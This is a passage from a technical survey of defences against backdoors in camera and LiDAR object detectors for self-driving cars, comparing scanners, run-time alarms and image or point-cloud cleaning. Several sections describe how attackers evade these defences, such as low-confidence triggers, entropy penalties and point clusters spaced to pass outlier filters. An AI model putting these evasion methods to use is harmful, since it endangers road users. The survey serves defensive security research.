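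Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ODSCAN*, extended the search to phantom objects and shifted boxes by treating the background as a class. An object that disappears changes from its own class to background, and a phantom changes from background to an object class. A shifted box combines the two. The scanner needs the weights and usually about 20 clean images per class, and works as follows:

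1. Put random patches on or near objects of each class, and record which wrong classes gain the highest scores. Keep the five most suspicious pairs of original and target class.
2. For each pair, optimise a trigger for 20 passes to push all relevant candidate boxes towards the target class.
3. For ten more passes, weight each box by its confidence in the target class, so that the search concentrates on boxes that respond.
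4. Throughout the search, confine the trigger to a polygon, formed by cutting off the corners of a square 5–10% as wide as the image.
5. Report a backdoor if the trigger succeeds on at least 60% of the images with an average target confidence of at least 0.8.

The first step saves the most time, cutting a scan from 8,565 seconds to 449. Neural Cleanse and two similar methods took about 50 hours per model because they tried every pair of classes.

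The polygon in step 4 counters attackers who train a model to respond only to the exact trigger and not to close copies. Unrestricted searches tend to produce scattered pixels, which don't trigger such a model. The confidence test in step 5 helps distinguish backdoor triggers from adversarial patches, which can fool clean detectors too. In an experiment with 12 clean and 12 backdoored models, ODSCAN wrongly flagged one clean model with the confidence test and four without it.

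### Results from the TrojAI competitions

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that ran competitions in backdoor scanning. Two rounds covered object detectors. Participants developed scanners on sets of clean and backdoored models, and the organisers scored the scanners on withheld models.

Cheng and colleagues' main comparison used 265 models trained on COCO, aerial photographs or synthetic street scenes with traffic signs. ODSCAN found 123 of the 129 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8 of the 136 clean ones, an accuracy of 95%. Four inversion methods adapted from image classifiers were 56–62% accurate. ODSCAN found 96% of the backdoors that cause misclassification, 94% of those that make objects disappear, 14 of the 16 that create phantom objects, and all 15 that shift bounding boxes.

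The two cut-offs in step 5 were chosen using TrojAI's development models, so results on the hidden models are a fairer measure of ODSCAN's performance. In the first detector round, ODSCAN scored an AUROC of 0.951, just behind the winner's 0.963. In the second, which had more varied datasets, architectures and attacks, it scored 0.926 and the next best method scored 0.763.

Some rival entries trained a classifier on the weights of known clean and backdoored models. Scanning a model this way takes only seconds, but the best such entry in the second round scored 0.694. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, found that weight analysis works best on small models with a good reference set and much less well on large ones. They call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach. They also found "natural" trojans,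 shortcuts that a clean model learns by itself and that an attacker could exploit. Detecting one reveals a real weakness but is not evidence that anyone sabotaged the model.

As with data screening, most alarms would be false if backdoors were rare. If one delivered detector in a hundred were backdoored, only about 14% of the models flagged at ODSCAN's error rates would have a backdoor. To check an alarm, the buyer can test the reconstructed patch on new images, or print it and photograph it on a real vehicle. The patch can also be used for repair. Cheng and colleagues cut the attack success rate almost to zero by fine-tuning on correctly labelled images containing the patch.

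The test closest to driving used KITTI camera images. Cheng and colleagues trained ten clean detectors and ten that reported pedestrians as cars when the trigger was present. ODSCAN correctly classified 19 of the 20 detectors as clean or backdoored. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one architecture and one type of attack.

### Triggers that ODSCAN misses

ODSCAN's accuracy depends on a good guess at the trigger's size. In a test on 24 models, it was 92% accurate when the search square was 6% as wide as the image. Accuracy fell to 67% when the square was 12% as wide as the image, and to 63% when it was 25% as wide. A roof object on a nearby car could easily span more than 6% of the image width. Running the scan at several sizes might help, though each additional run could raise a false alarm.

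The scanner failed completely on a pattern spread across the whole image, because the trigger it reconstructed worked on only 10% of the images, far below the cut-off. When Cheng and colleagues removed the polygon restriction, the search found a trigger that worked every time. They consider such patterns impractical in the physical world, which is a fair judgement for stickers but less so for an attacker who can alter the camera feed.

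It is harder to judge how well inspection detects triggers that combine ordinary objects. Cheng and colleagues tested backdoors that activate when two kinds of object appear in the same image, and ODSCAN was at least 95% accurate because it could reconstruct a patch resembling one of the objects. Zhao and colleagues argue that their umbrella attack, CIS-BA, defeats Django because the attack's trigger is a spatial relation instead of a local pattern, but they give no detection figures. ODSCAN's result weakens that argument, since a search might find an umbrella-like patch that works above a person. The patch would have to cover the right area, though, and an umbrella wider than the person under it may not fit in the search square.

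Cheng and colleagues also tested ODSCAN against attackers who know how it works. It found all 30 models in which the attacker had combined several effects, such as phantom objects and misclassification. It also reconstructed triggers in the form of a hollow circle, an irregular polygon and a traffic sign, but the researchers supplied the target class in these tests, so they checked only part of the procedure.

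In their third adaptive attack, which is more worrying, the attacker trains the model to report the wrong class with a confidence of only 0.8, 0.6 or 0.51. ODSCAN still reconstructed triggers that worked on every image, but their average confidence was 0.73, 0.57 and 0.50 respectively, all below its cut-off of 0.8. Cheng and colleagues count this as robust because the same search reached only 0.002 on a clean model. Yet they measured an average of about 0.8 for adversarial patches on five clean models. Lowering the cut-off enough to catch the attack would therefore probably bring back many of the false alarms the cut-off was meant to prevent.

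Attackers can also interfere with the search for a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, which changes how a classifier responds to inputs near the trigger so that gradient descent no longer finds it. They do not report a version for object detectors.

### Counting classes on clean images

Zeng and colleagues object that scanners such as ODSCAN are impractical for users who cannot see inside the model. DistScan, the method by Wang and colleagues, does not need the weights. It relies on the observation that the candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression roughly reproduce how common each class was in training, and that poisoning shifts the proportions even on images without a trigger. The defender follows these steps:

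1. Collect clean images. For a one-stage detector such as YOLOv5, use whole images. For the two-stage Faster R-CNN, use crops of single objects, ten per class, because its classification stage learns from regions instead of whole scenes.
2. Run the detector and keep every candidate box with a confidence of at least 0.0005.
3. Count the boxes in each class and divide by the total, which gives the distribution P.
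4. Do the same with the object counts in the training labels, which gives Q.
5. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q, and flag the model if it exceeds a threshold.

With M as the average of P and Q, the divergence is

JS = ½ Σ P·log<sub>2</sub>(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log<sub>2</sub>(Q/M)

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no class in common. Take a detector with three classes and a backdoor that turns other objects into cyclists:

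| Class | Training labels (Q) | Candidate boxes (P) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pedestrian | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cyclist | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The sum over P is 0.5·log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.6) + 0 + 0.3·log<sub>2</sub>(0.3/0.2) = 0.044. The sum over Q is 0.7·log<sub>2</sub>(0.7/0.6) + 0 + 0.1·log<sub>2</sub>(0.1/0.2) = 0.056. Their average is the divergence, 0.050. A clean model with proportions of 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11 would have a divergence of 0.0004, so any threshold between 0.0004 and 0.050 would separate the two models.

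Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on 288 models trained on VOC or COCO photographs. In the backdoor attacks, a single trigger changed every object's class, hid all objects or filled the image with phantom objects. They compared DistScan with ODSCAN and with module-inconsistency scanning, from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, Liang and Li, 2024). Module-inconsistency scanning checks whether the two parts of a two-stage detector, one proposing regions and the other classifying them, disagree unusually often, so it cannot inspect YOLO, which has only one stage. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two datasets.

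| Effect of the trigger | DistScan on YOLOv5 | DistScan on Faster R-CNN | Module inconsistency on Faster R-CNN | ODSCAN on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom objects | 100% | 94% | 50% | 50% |
| Disappearance | 99% | 97% | 83% | 50% |
| Misclassification | 96% | 96% | 72% | 50% |

DistScan averaged 96.99% overall. Its reported lead of 27.32 points over the best applicable competing method matches only the Faster R-CNN results, where DistScan averaged 95.8% and the module inconsistency method averaged 68.5%.

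Module inconsistency had an AUROC of 0.00 against phantom objects, meaning that every backdoored model scored lower than every clean one. The score separated the models, but the method assumes that backdoored models score higher, and a buyer would not know which direction to expect.

ODSCAN scored 50% because it classified every model as clean, but in Cheng and colleagues' own test of the same misclassification attack, it was 95–100% accurate on three architectures. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to its search for local triggers and specific pairs of classes, and add that it allows only single-colour patches. The published method, however, optimises the pattern as well as the outline, and it reconstructed a traffic sign. The two groups also used different datasets and mostly different architectures. Before relying on ODSCAN, a buyer should plant a few backdoors in models of the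 same type and check that it finds them.

### How far to trust the 97%

Wang and colleagues set each method's threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the models under test. For YOLOv5 on COCO, DistScan flagged one of the 18 clean models in the disappearance test but none of the same models in the other two tests, so the threshold must have differed between attacks. A buyer does not know which attack to expect, so the 97% is better read as an upper limit.

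AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 in the main tests. On 360 further models, which added two architectures and attacks on individual objects, the average fell to 0.87, compared with 0.73 for module inconsistency and 0.58 for ODSCAN. Attacks on individual objects are closer to a sticker on one car, so 0.87 is probably the more relevant figure for driving. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing the threshold from clean models only. A buyer could do the same, but would need several clean detectors of the same type.

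The main tests also included only backdoors strong enough to cut mAP below 5% whenever the trigger was present. A weaker backdoor might shift the class counts less.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the settings. Raising the minimum confidence from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut accuracy for Faster R-CNN on COCO from 95% to 68%. Using whole images instead of crops cut accuracy on VOC from 96% to 68%. A buyer with a new architecture and no known backdoored models for comparison would have trouble telling whether the settings were right.

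The clean images in these tests came from the same datasets as the training data. If a buyer tests a detector in a city with many more cyclists than there were in the training data, the class counts may shift even if the detector has no backdoor.

The training frequencies are another weak point, because the supplier under suspicion may provide them. A dishonest supplier could run DistScan on the backdoored model and report frequencies that match its output. An attacker who controls training could also penalise any shift in the class counts. The main experiments cover neither case.

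### Resized boxes, LiDAR and fusion

DistScan would probably miss a backdoor that only resizes boxes, such as MOBA, the rear-window plate attack. Shortening a car's box does not change its class, so the class counts can stay the same. This is an inference, since no such attack was tested, and poisoned training could still shift the counts as a side effect. Wang and colleagues left out box position and scale because photographs offer no reference for either. LiDAR boxes have a reference for size, because they are measured in metres and most cars are similar in length. A defender could compare predicted lengths with those in the training labels, but this would only help if the backdoor also changed box sizes on clean scans.

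ODSCAN found every backdoor that shifted boxes, which suggests it might also find some resizing attacks. But its search only rewards changes in class scores, so if a trigger shrinks a box without making any candidate change class, the loss doesn't guide the search towards that trigger. The loss would have to reward changes in length, width and height directly.

The tests of Django, ODSCAN and DistScan used only camera images, so they provide no evidence that these methods work on LiDAR or fusion detectors. DistScan should be the easiest to adapt because LiDAR detectors also produce scored candidate boxes. But a detector with only three classes, as in many KITTI experiments, would have fewer class proportions in which a shift could appear.

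Trigger inversion would need a new search, in which the defender optimises the positions and intensities of added LiDAR points and penalises their number or extent. A penalty on the number of points would favour small clusters over the 1,000 points that MIRAGE adds. Without that penalty, the search might find clusters that also hide pedestrians from clean detectors, and the scanner would then flag almost every model. For a fusion detector, the defender would have to search over both camera and LiDAR inputs, and the two versions of the trigger would have to describe the same physical object.

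## Filtering camera images while the vehicle drives

If a backdoor survives training and inspection, the last chance to stop it is when the camera captures the trigger. One approach, an alarm, checks each image for signs of a trigger, but the vehicle then needs a separate rule for handling suspect frames. The other, cleaning, alters every image so that the trigger stops working and the detector's bounding boxes remain usable. Researchers have tested both approaches on COCO and VOC photographs and on pictures of traffic signs, but not on driving video.

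### Predictions that persist under perturbation

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built an alarm for image classifiers on a side effect of strong triggers. Laying a second picture over a clean image usually changes the predicted class, but a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's class. The alarm works as follows:

1. Blend the incoming image with N randomly chosen clean images, which gives N perturbed copies.
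2. Run the classifier on each copy and calculate the entropy of its class probabilities, H = −Σ p·log<sub>2</sub>(p).
3. Average the entropy over the copies.
4. Raise an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads probability across the classes. With four classes, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.24, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.85. The defender can set the threshold without any examples of the trigger by fitting a normal distribution to the average entropies of clean images and picking an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 1%.

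On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.53, and an entropy threshold of 0.081 gave a 1% false-alarm rate. At that threshold, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images. It also worked when the trigger was a faint cartoon covering the whole image, which is far too large for most trigger-inversion methods. With ten copies, STRIP added 6.1 ms to the 4.6 ms the classifier needed for one small image.

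Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a vehicle. Six cameras recording 10 frames a second produce 60 images a second, so the filter would raise a false alarm about every 1.7 seconds.

STRIP works poorly against triggers that affect only certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained a classifier in which the trigger changed the predicted label to "horse" for 98% of images from seven classes, but for only 12–20% of images of ships and trucks. They concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such a backdoor unless the defender has triggered examples. A backdoor that hides only pedestrians is also class-specific.

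Gao and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by blending triggered images with other pictures, giving the blends random labels and adding them to the training data. The entropies of clean and triggered images then overlapped, and the backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time. They argue that the defender would notice a problem with the model, because clean images now had entropies above 3, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten classes.

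*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows how an attacker can remove that clue by retraining the model with extra penalties that keep the entropy of clean and triggered images nearly identical, before and after retraining. The backdoor still worked 95% of the time, and clean accuracy was 97%. An attacker who controls the weights can therefore get past STRIP's threshold.

### Perturbing one box at a time

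Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP to the detector Faster R-CNN by averaging the entropy over all predicted boxes. This version missed at least 30% of the poisoned images for each of their four attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Their method, Detector Cleanse, examines each box separately. It blends 100 crops of clean objects into part of the box, one at a time, and averages the entropy of the resulting class scores.

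Detector Cleanse flags the image if any box's average entropy is outside the interval m ± Δ. A phantom or misclassified object should have low entropy, because the trigger keeps producing the same class. A disappearance trigger should raise the entropy, because it cancels the object's features and leaves no class with a clearly higher score than the others. The high-entropy check works only if the detector still returns a low-confidence box where the object was.

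Chan and colleagues estimated a mean entropy of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15 from clean objects. They set m to 0.51 and tested three values of Δ on 500 clean and 500 poisoned VOC images. With Δ = 0.3, accuracy was 91% for phantom objects, 89% for regional misclassification, 87% for disappearance and 83% for global misclassification.

The reported error rates are too low. For phantom objects, Chan and colleagues list 4.1% missed attacks and 4.9% false alarms. These figures and the 91.0% accuracy add up to exactly 100%, so they must be shares of all 1,000 images. Half the images were clean and half were poisoned, so the actual rates are twice as high: the method missed about 8% of poisoned images and flagged about 10% of clean ones. For disappearance, the same correction gives 15% missed and 10% flagged.

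False alarms would probably be more frequent in traffic, because frames contain more objects and a single unusual box is enough to flag a frame. VOC has about 2.5 labelled objects per image, so a 10% false-alarm rate per image corresponds to roughly 4% per object. With KITTI's 5.3 objects per frame, the method would flag about 20% of clean frames if the errors were independent.

Chan and colleagues did not test Detector Cleanse against an adaptive attacker, and it performed much worse in a later comparison. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured an average AUROC of only 0.63–0.66 for Detector Cleanse, depending on the detector and dataset. STRIP scored 0.53–0.57, barely better than guessing.

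### Changing backgrounds and adding stop signs

The same study introduces TRACE, an alarm that changes the scene around the objects. Detectors rely partly on context, so their confidence in a real object varies with the background. Their confidence in a phantom object produced by a trigger depends much less on context and stays nearly constant.

A phantom at least has a box to examine, which a vanished object does not. TRACE therefore looks for disappearance triggers by pasting small stop signs into the image. Detectors recognise stop signs almost anywhere, so a sudden drop in confidence at one position suggests that something nearby is suppressing detections. If the sign covers the trigger, the hidden object may also reappear. The steps are:

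1. Faintly blend 30 unrelated backgrounds into the image, one at a time, and record the confidence of each object.
2. Calculate the variance of each object's confidence and take the smallest, V<sub>background</sub>. Leave out objects that look like a reference picture of their class, since real stop signs are also recognised steadily.
3. Paste stop signs at random positions in 50 rounds. Calculate the variance, V<sub>sign</sub>, of a measure that combines abrupt changes in the sign's confidence with the appearance of new objects.
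4. Calculate the score σ(V<sub>sign</sub>) − σ(V<sub>background</sub>), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>), and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold γ.

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25. The background term can therefore change the score by at most about 0.06, and the defender has to set γ precisely to catch phantom objects. Zhang and colleagues chose γ from experience, but report that even γ = 0 gave a higher average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) than Detector Cleanse did at its best threshold.

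TRACE was tested against seven attacks on three camera detectors, using COCO, VOC and synthetic traffic-sign images. Its average AUROC was 0.82–0.91, depending on the detector and dataset. It did worse, at 0.75–0.85, on backdoors that activate when two ordinary objects appear together, such as the person and umbrella in CIS-BA.

In the adaptive test, the attacker controls training and adds a penalty whenever clean and triggered images respond differently to TRACE's changes. A larger penalty weight hides the trigger better but weakens the backdoor:

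| Penalty weight | Phantom: AUROC / ASR | Disappearance: AUROC / ASR | Misclassification: AUROC / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.94 / 98% | 0.85 / 89% | 0.93 / 95% |
| 0.00005 | 0.88 / 94% | 0.79 / 84% | 0.89 / 93% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75 / 84% | 0.58 / 75% | 0.70 / 81% |
| 0.0005 | 0.62 / 73% | 0.59 / 58% | 0.61 / 68% |

Zhang and colleagues regard this as evidence of robustness because the attack becomes so much less successful, but that is too optimistic for a vehicle. At a weight of 0.0001, the disappearance trigger still hides three out of four objects, and TRACE detects it little better than chance.

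AutoDetect, the autoencoder for screening training images, could in principle also screen images while the vehicle drives, because its only input is the image. Liezenga and colleagues report a higher AUROC for it than TRACE's published 0.924 on COCO and 0.939 on VOC, but the two evaluations used different patches, so the comparison is rough.

### Corrupting and restoring the image

ZIP, a cleaning method for image classifiers, turns the image grey, blurs it, and then repairs it with a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images by removing noise step by step. Its success depends on the trigger. In the CIFAR-10 tests reported in *Lite-BD* (2026), ZIP cut the attack success rate to 6% for a trigger blended into the whole image, but left it at 100% for a small patch. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes such failures to ZIP treating every trigger the same way.

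ODPure, the method by Zeng and colleagues, damages the image in many different ways instead. They observed that most kinds of damage reduce a detector's accuracy on real objects to a similar degree, while a trigger may fail completely under one kind and survive another. In their tests with a chessboard trigger, defocus blur stopped most attacks, but changing the contrast had almost no effect. ODPure works in five steps:

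1. Make 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 corruptions at three severities. There are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression).
2. Restore each copy with DiffBIR, a model already trained on other images. Its first stage recovers the rough layout, and its second uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to redraw edges and textures.
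3. Run the detector on all 45 restored copies and sort the boxes by class.
4. Within each class, look for groups of at least ten boxes in nearly the same place, and discard isolated boxes.
5. Output the most confident box from each group.

In step 4, the distance between two boxes is

D = (1 − IoU) + √((Δx² + Δy²)/2)

where Δx and Δy are the distances between their centres as fractions of the image's width and height. Two boxes count as neighbours if D is at most 0.5. For example, if their IoU is 0.7 and their centres differ by 2% of the image width, D is 0.30 + 0.014, or about 0.31.

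A detector normally returns one box per object, so ten neighbouring boxes mean that about ten of the 45 copies agree. This rule makes it easier to recover a hidden object than to remove a phantom, because a hidden pedestrian needs to reappear in only ten copies (22%), while a phantom has to vanish from at least 36. ODPure also groups each class separately, so it could report the same object twice. If the detector labels an object a car in 20 copies and a person in 15, both boxes remain in the output.

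On COCO with YOLO, ODPure cut the success rate of misclassification attacks from 94.6% to 1.5% and raised mAP on the triggered images from 0.4% to 52.0%, almost the 52.8% measured on clean images. ZIP cut the success rate to 2.8% but raised mAP only to 30.6%. Faster R-CNN was harder to protect, and 16–17% of misclassification attacks on it still succeeded. ODPure removed every phantom object on both detectors and both datasets.

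Disappearance attacks still hid 19–28% of people with the trigger. Some of these people may be small or partly covered, and the detector might miss them in a restored image even without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues do not separate these misses from those the trigger caused.

The restoration step is essential, because without it disappearance attacks on YOLO still succeeded 88% of the time on VOC and 95% on COCO. The benefit of using 45 copies is less consistent. A version that used only defocus blur, followed by restoration, left the attack success rate at 30% on COCO and 37% on VOC, compared with 25% and 21% for the full method. Zeng and colleagues had already found that defocus blur was the most effective corruption against this trigger, but a real defender would not know this.

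### Triggers that survive cleaning

Zeng and colleagues tested two triggers chosen to get past ODPure. The first was a picture of a Poké Ball, a red-and-white ball from Pokémon, which the diffusion model might restore as if it were a real object. The second was a solid white patch, which has no texture for noise or blur to destroy. The table shows the range of ASR after cleaning across two detectors and two datasets.

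| Attack | Chessboard | Poké Ball | White patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 1.5–17.4% | 19.8–46.0% | 52.9–72.6% |
| Disappearance | 18.9–28.0% | 17.8–35.1% | 24.4–56.4% |
| Phantom object | 0% | 6.7–29.2% | 37.0–57.0% |

ODPure's largest relative reduction in ASR against the white patch was 56%, for disappearance on COCO with Faster R-CNN, and its reductions for misclassification were only 22–35%. These detailed results do not support Zeng and colleagues' statement that ODPure still reduced ASR by over 60% against this trigger. The white patch was also smaller than the chessboard in the misclassification and disappearance tests, at 15 × 15 pixels instead of 29 × 29. Plain white areas are common on vehicles and signs, so a white patch is a realistic trigger.

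All the triggers were digital and half transparent. A real sticker is opaque, which might make it harder to filter out, although changes in distance and lighting could weaken it.

A more capable attacker could also train the detector on restored copies of triggered images, so it learns to recognise whatever remains of the trigger after cleaning. Zeng and colleagues changed only the trigger's appearance. Abbasi and colleagues warn that triggers designed to survive image transformations can get past run-time defences in general.

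A more basic problem with cleaning is that it is meant to preserve ordinary objects, which can themselves be triggers. If ODPure works as intended on a CIS-BA scene, it restores both the person and the umbrella, and the backdoor still activates. The mug used in DETOUR could survive for the same reason.

### Computing cost on a vehicle

All of these methods process each image many times. The table shows the extra work for six cameras at 10 frames a second, assuming five predicted boxes per image for Detector Cleanse.

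| Method | Extra work per image | Extra work per second |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP with 10 copies | 10 classifier runs | 600 runs |
| TRACE | About 80 detector runs | 4,800 runs |
| Detector Cleanse | 500 perturbed boxes | 30,000 boxes |
| ODPure | 45 restorations and 45 detector runs | 2,700 of each |

ODPure is by far the slowest because each restoration involves many passes through a large diffusion model. It takes about 15 seconds per image on one RTX 3090 graphics card, according to Zeng and colleagues. At that speed, processing 60 images a second would take about 900 cards. Zeng and colleagues hope to cut the number of diffusion steps by a factor of ten, but even if that made the whole method ten times faster, a vehicle would need 90 cards. Each image would still take 1.5 seconds on a single card, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 30 m. For now, they recommend ODPure for work such as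 offline safety audits and cleaning datasets.

A vehicle could save computation by cleaning only the images that an alarm flags. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would clean 0.6 images a second, which would need about nine cards at the current speed. But if a car with a real trigger drove in front of one camera, the vehicle would need 150 cards to clean all ten frames a second from that camera, so the system would be most likely to fall behind during an attack.

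*Kill it with FIRE* (2026) proposes a repair for flagged inputs that takes less computation, and gives autonomous driving as its main example. The method adjusts the network's internal features while the network processes the image, without a diffusion model or any change to the weights. However, the defender needs access to the model's internals and a separate way to flag inputs, and the tests measured classification accuracy, not the quality of bounding boxes.

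Video could make alarms more reliable, because a trigger on the car ahead stays in view for many frames. A vehicle might respond only after five alarms in a row. If each clean frame had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, only one in 100,000 five-frame sequences would cause a false response. The real rate would probably be higher, because consecutive frames are so similar that a harmless object that sets off the alarm once will probably do so again. Measuring that rate would require recordings from a moving vehicle.

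## Filtering LiDAR scans while the vehicle drives

A LiDAR filter can delete suspicious points, rebuild an object's surface, or check whether a prediction stays the same when part of the scan is missing. Researchers developed most of these methods for single objects, often sampled from computer-generated models, not for driving scans of about 100,000 points. Several also target adversarial attacks, so their good results may not carry over to backdoors.

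### Deleting isolated points

Statistical outlier removal assumes that unwanted points lie unusually far from their neighbours. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, use it as the first step of a longer defence. For each point i, the filter calculates d<sub>i</sub>, the mean distance to the k nearest points. It then takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances over the whole cloud, and deletes the point if

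d<sub>i</sub> > μ + ασ

Zhou and colleagues set k = 2 and α = 1.1. If a driving scan has μ = 0.20 m and σ = 0.10 m, the limit is 0.31 m. Suppose an attacker adds 250 points scattered evenly through a sphere of 1 m radius, the starting shape of the MIRAGE trigger. For n random points in a sphere of radius R, the nearest neighbour is on average about 0.89·R/n<sup>1/3</sup> away and the second nearest 1.19·R/n<sup>1/3</sup>. These distances are 0.14 m and 0.19 m here, so d<sub>i</sub> is about 0.17 m and the filter keeps nearly the whole trigger. But it deletes a distant pedestrian whose returns lie 0.4 m apart, because that spacing exceeds the limit.

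LiDAR points spread apart with distance, so a single limit on point spacing for the whole scan mainly removes distant objects. A limit that increases with distance would keep a distant pedestrian in the scan, but it would also let the trigger through.

Some versions of the filter also delete points whose neighbours are unusually close, below μ − ασ, which is 0.09 m in this example. That should catch MIRAGE as Parsons and Li deployed it, because they inserted each of the 250 points four times, with the copies millimetres apart, so a point's two nearest neighbours are copies of itself. The lower limit would also remove returns from nearby cars wherever the returns are less than 9 cm apart. An attacker could leave out the copies, which lowered the median misclassification rate only from 33% to 28% across Parsons and Li's tests.

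### Clusters shaped to pass the filter

In *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) designed a trigger, a cluster of 32 points close to the object, to get past the two-sided filter. The attacker trains a substitute classifier on a small separate dataset and uses it to find a position where an added point shifts the object's classification towards the target class. The attacker then adjusts the cluster's radius until the spacing of its points matches the median spacing of the object's points.

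The attack was tested on ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer models of everyday objects, and on objects cut out of KITTI scans. For ModelNet40, 15 poisoned samples were added to 8,843 clean ones, and for KITTI, 30 were added to 1,800. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on PointNet, a classifier that works directly on points, with the filter set to k = 2 and α = 1.1.

| Cluster | ModelNet40, no filter | ModelNet40, filter | KITTI human → vehicle, filter | KITTI vehicle → human, filter |
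|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 92–95% | 2–63% | 97% | 88% |
| Matched spacing, on a sphere | 93–100% | 90–100% | 99.7% | 85% |
| Matched spacing, inside a ball | 90–100% | 87–100% | 99% | 91% |
| Matched spacing, on a half sphere | 93–100% | 81–95% | 92% | 91% |

Matching the spacing made a large difference on the computer models, but on KITTI even the fixed cluster passed the filter. A likely reason is that the spacing of real LiDAR returns varies more, which increases σ and makes the filter more permissive. The KITTI test also used only objects with at least 256 points, far more than an average pedestrian returns, so it provides little evidence about distant people.

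A physical trigger may not need this adjustment. Xiang and colleagues point out that a sensor scans an added object at about the same density as its surroundings, so the points on a ball carried by a pedestrian are spaced normally.

Other triggers leave no points for a position-based filter to delete. The attack in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) bends parts of the object slightly, and differently for each sample, so that the backdoor survives both outlier removal and rotation. An attacker can make these changes more easily in data files than on a real car. The intensity trigger in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* also gets past the filter, because it moves no points.

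### Rebuilding the surface

DUP-Net removes outliers, then uses an upsampling network to add points along the estimated surface, replacing any that an attacker or the filter removed. For ModelNet40, the network doubles the number of points per object from 1,024 to 2,048. In tests on PointNet, the defence reduced accuracy on unaltered objects from 88.3% to 86.3%. When an attacker shifted points to fool the classifier, accuracy was 0.7% without a defence, 81.4% with outlier removal alone and 84.5% with both steps.

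The results for added objects are more relevant to triggers such as roof boxes. When the attacker added three small objects to the point cloud, DUP-Net raised accuracy from 2.7% to 68.4%, but deleting 500 points at random raised it to 92.4%. Random deletion is unlikely to work as well against a backdoor. When Xiang and colleagues discarded half of all points at random, their attack still succeeded at least 87% of the time.

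Wu, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *IF-Defense*, also start with outlier removal, but then move the remaining points instead of adding new ones. A network trained on clean objects estimates where the surface should be. Over 200 small steps, the method adjusts the points to minimise

L<sub>surface</sub> + λ·L<sub>spacing</sub>

The first term pulls points towards the estimated surface, and the second pushes close neighbours apart. An earlier version rebuilt the surface as a mesh and sampled new points from it, but in one example this removed a chair's legs, and PointNet misclassified the chair as a monitor. Bicycle frames and pedestrians' limbs are similarly thin.

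IF-Defense worked better than DUP-Net when the attacker removed 200 important points from each object. PointNet's accuracy was 40% without a defence, 47% with DUP-Net and about 65% with IF-Defense. IF-Defense also worked better with another classifier, DGCNN, whose accuracy on clean objects was 91.5% without a defence, 88–89% with IF-Defense and 53.5% with DUP-Net. The points that DUP-Net added probably looked unfamiliar to DGCNN, and a detector trained on raw scans could have the same problem with points that no laser beam produced.

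Neither study tested a backdoor. Both methods are designed to recover a plausible surface, but a trigger such as a plate on a rear window or a cargo bag on a roof already has one, so a good reconstruction could preserve it. A network that has learned only ordinary car shapes might smooth the trigger away, along with harmless luggage.

Zhou and colleagues expected DUP-Net's outlier removal to be hard to bypass because it is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot directly calculate how moving a point changes the result. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) still found DUP-Net fragile, since an attacker can optimise through the upsampling network and the classifier together. A backdoor attacker can avoid such calculations by trying several triggers and keeping one that survives the filter.

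### Checking whether a label survives

PointCRT, a 2023 method by Hu and colleagues, adapts to point clouds the idea behind STRIP, which detects triggers in camera images. It corrupts the input to different degrees and flags a possible trigger if the predicted label stays the same. It needs no knowledge of the trigger, but Lan, Yang and colleagues note in *CloudFort* (2024) that it needs clean samples for reference.

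Their own method, CloudFort, needs neither clean samples nor the training data. It assumes that the trigger occupies a small region and that the classifier can still recognise an object with part of it missing:

1. Divide the space around the object into eight regions with three perpendicular planes.
2. Make eight copies of the object, each without the points in one region.
3. Repeat with the planes rotated by 45° about each of the three axes, which gives 32 copies in four sets.
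4. Classify every copy.
5. Suspect a trigger if the labels disagree within three sets and there are at most three different labels overall, or if they disagree within all four sets and there are at most four. More labels suggest that the missing parts merely confused the classifier.
6. If there is no suspicion, keep the original prediction. Otherwise, choose the label whose number of votes is closest to four.

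In the ideal case, each set has one copy without the trigger. The attacker's class then gets 28 votes and the true class four.

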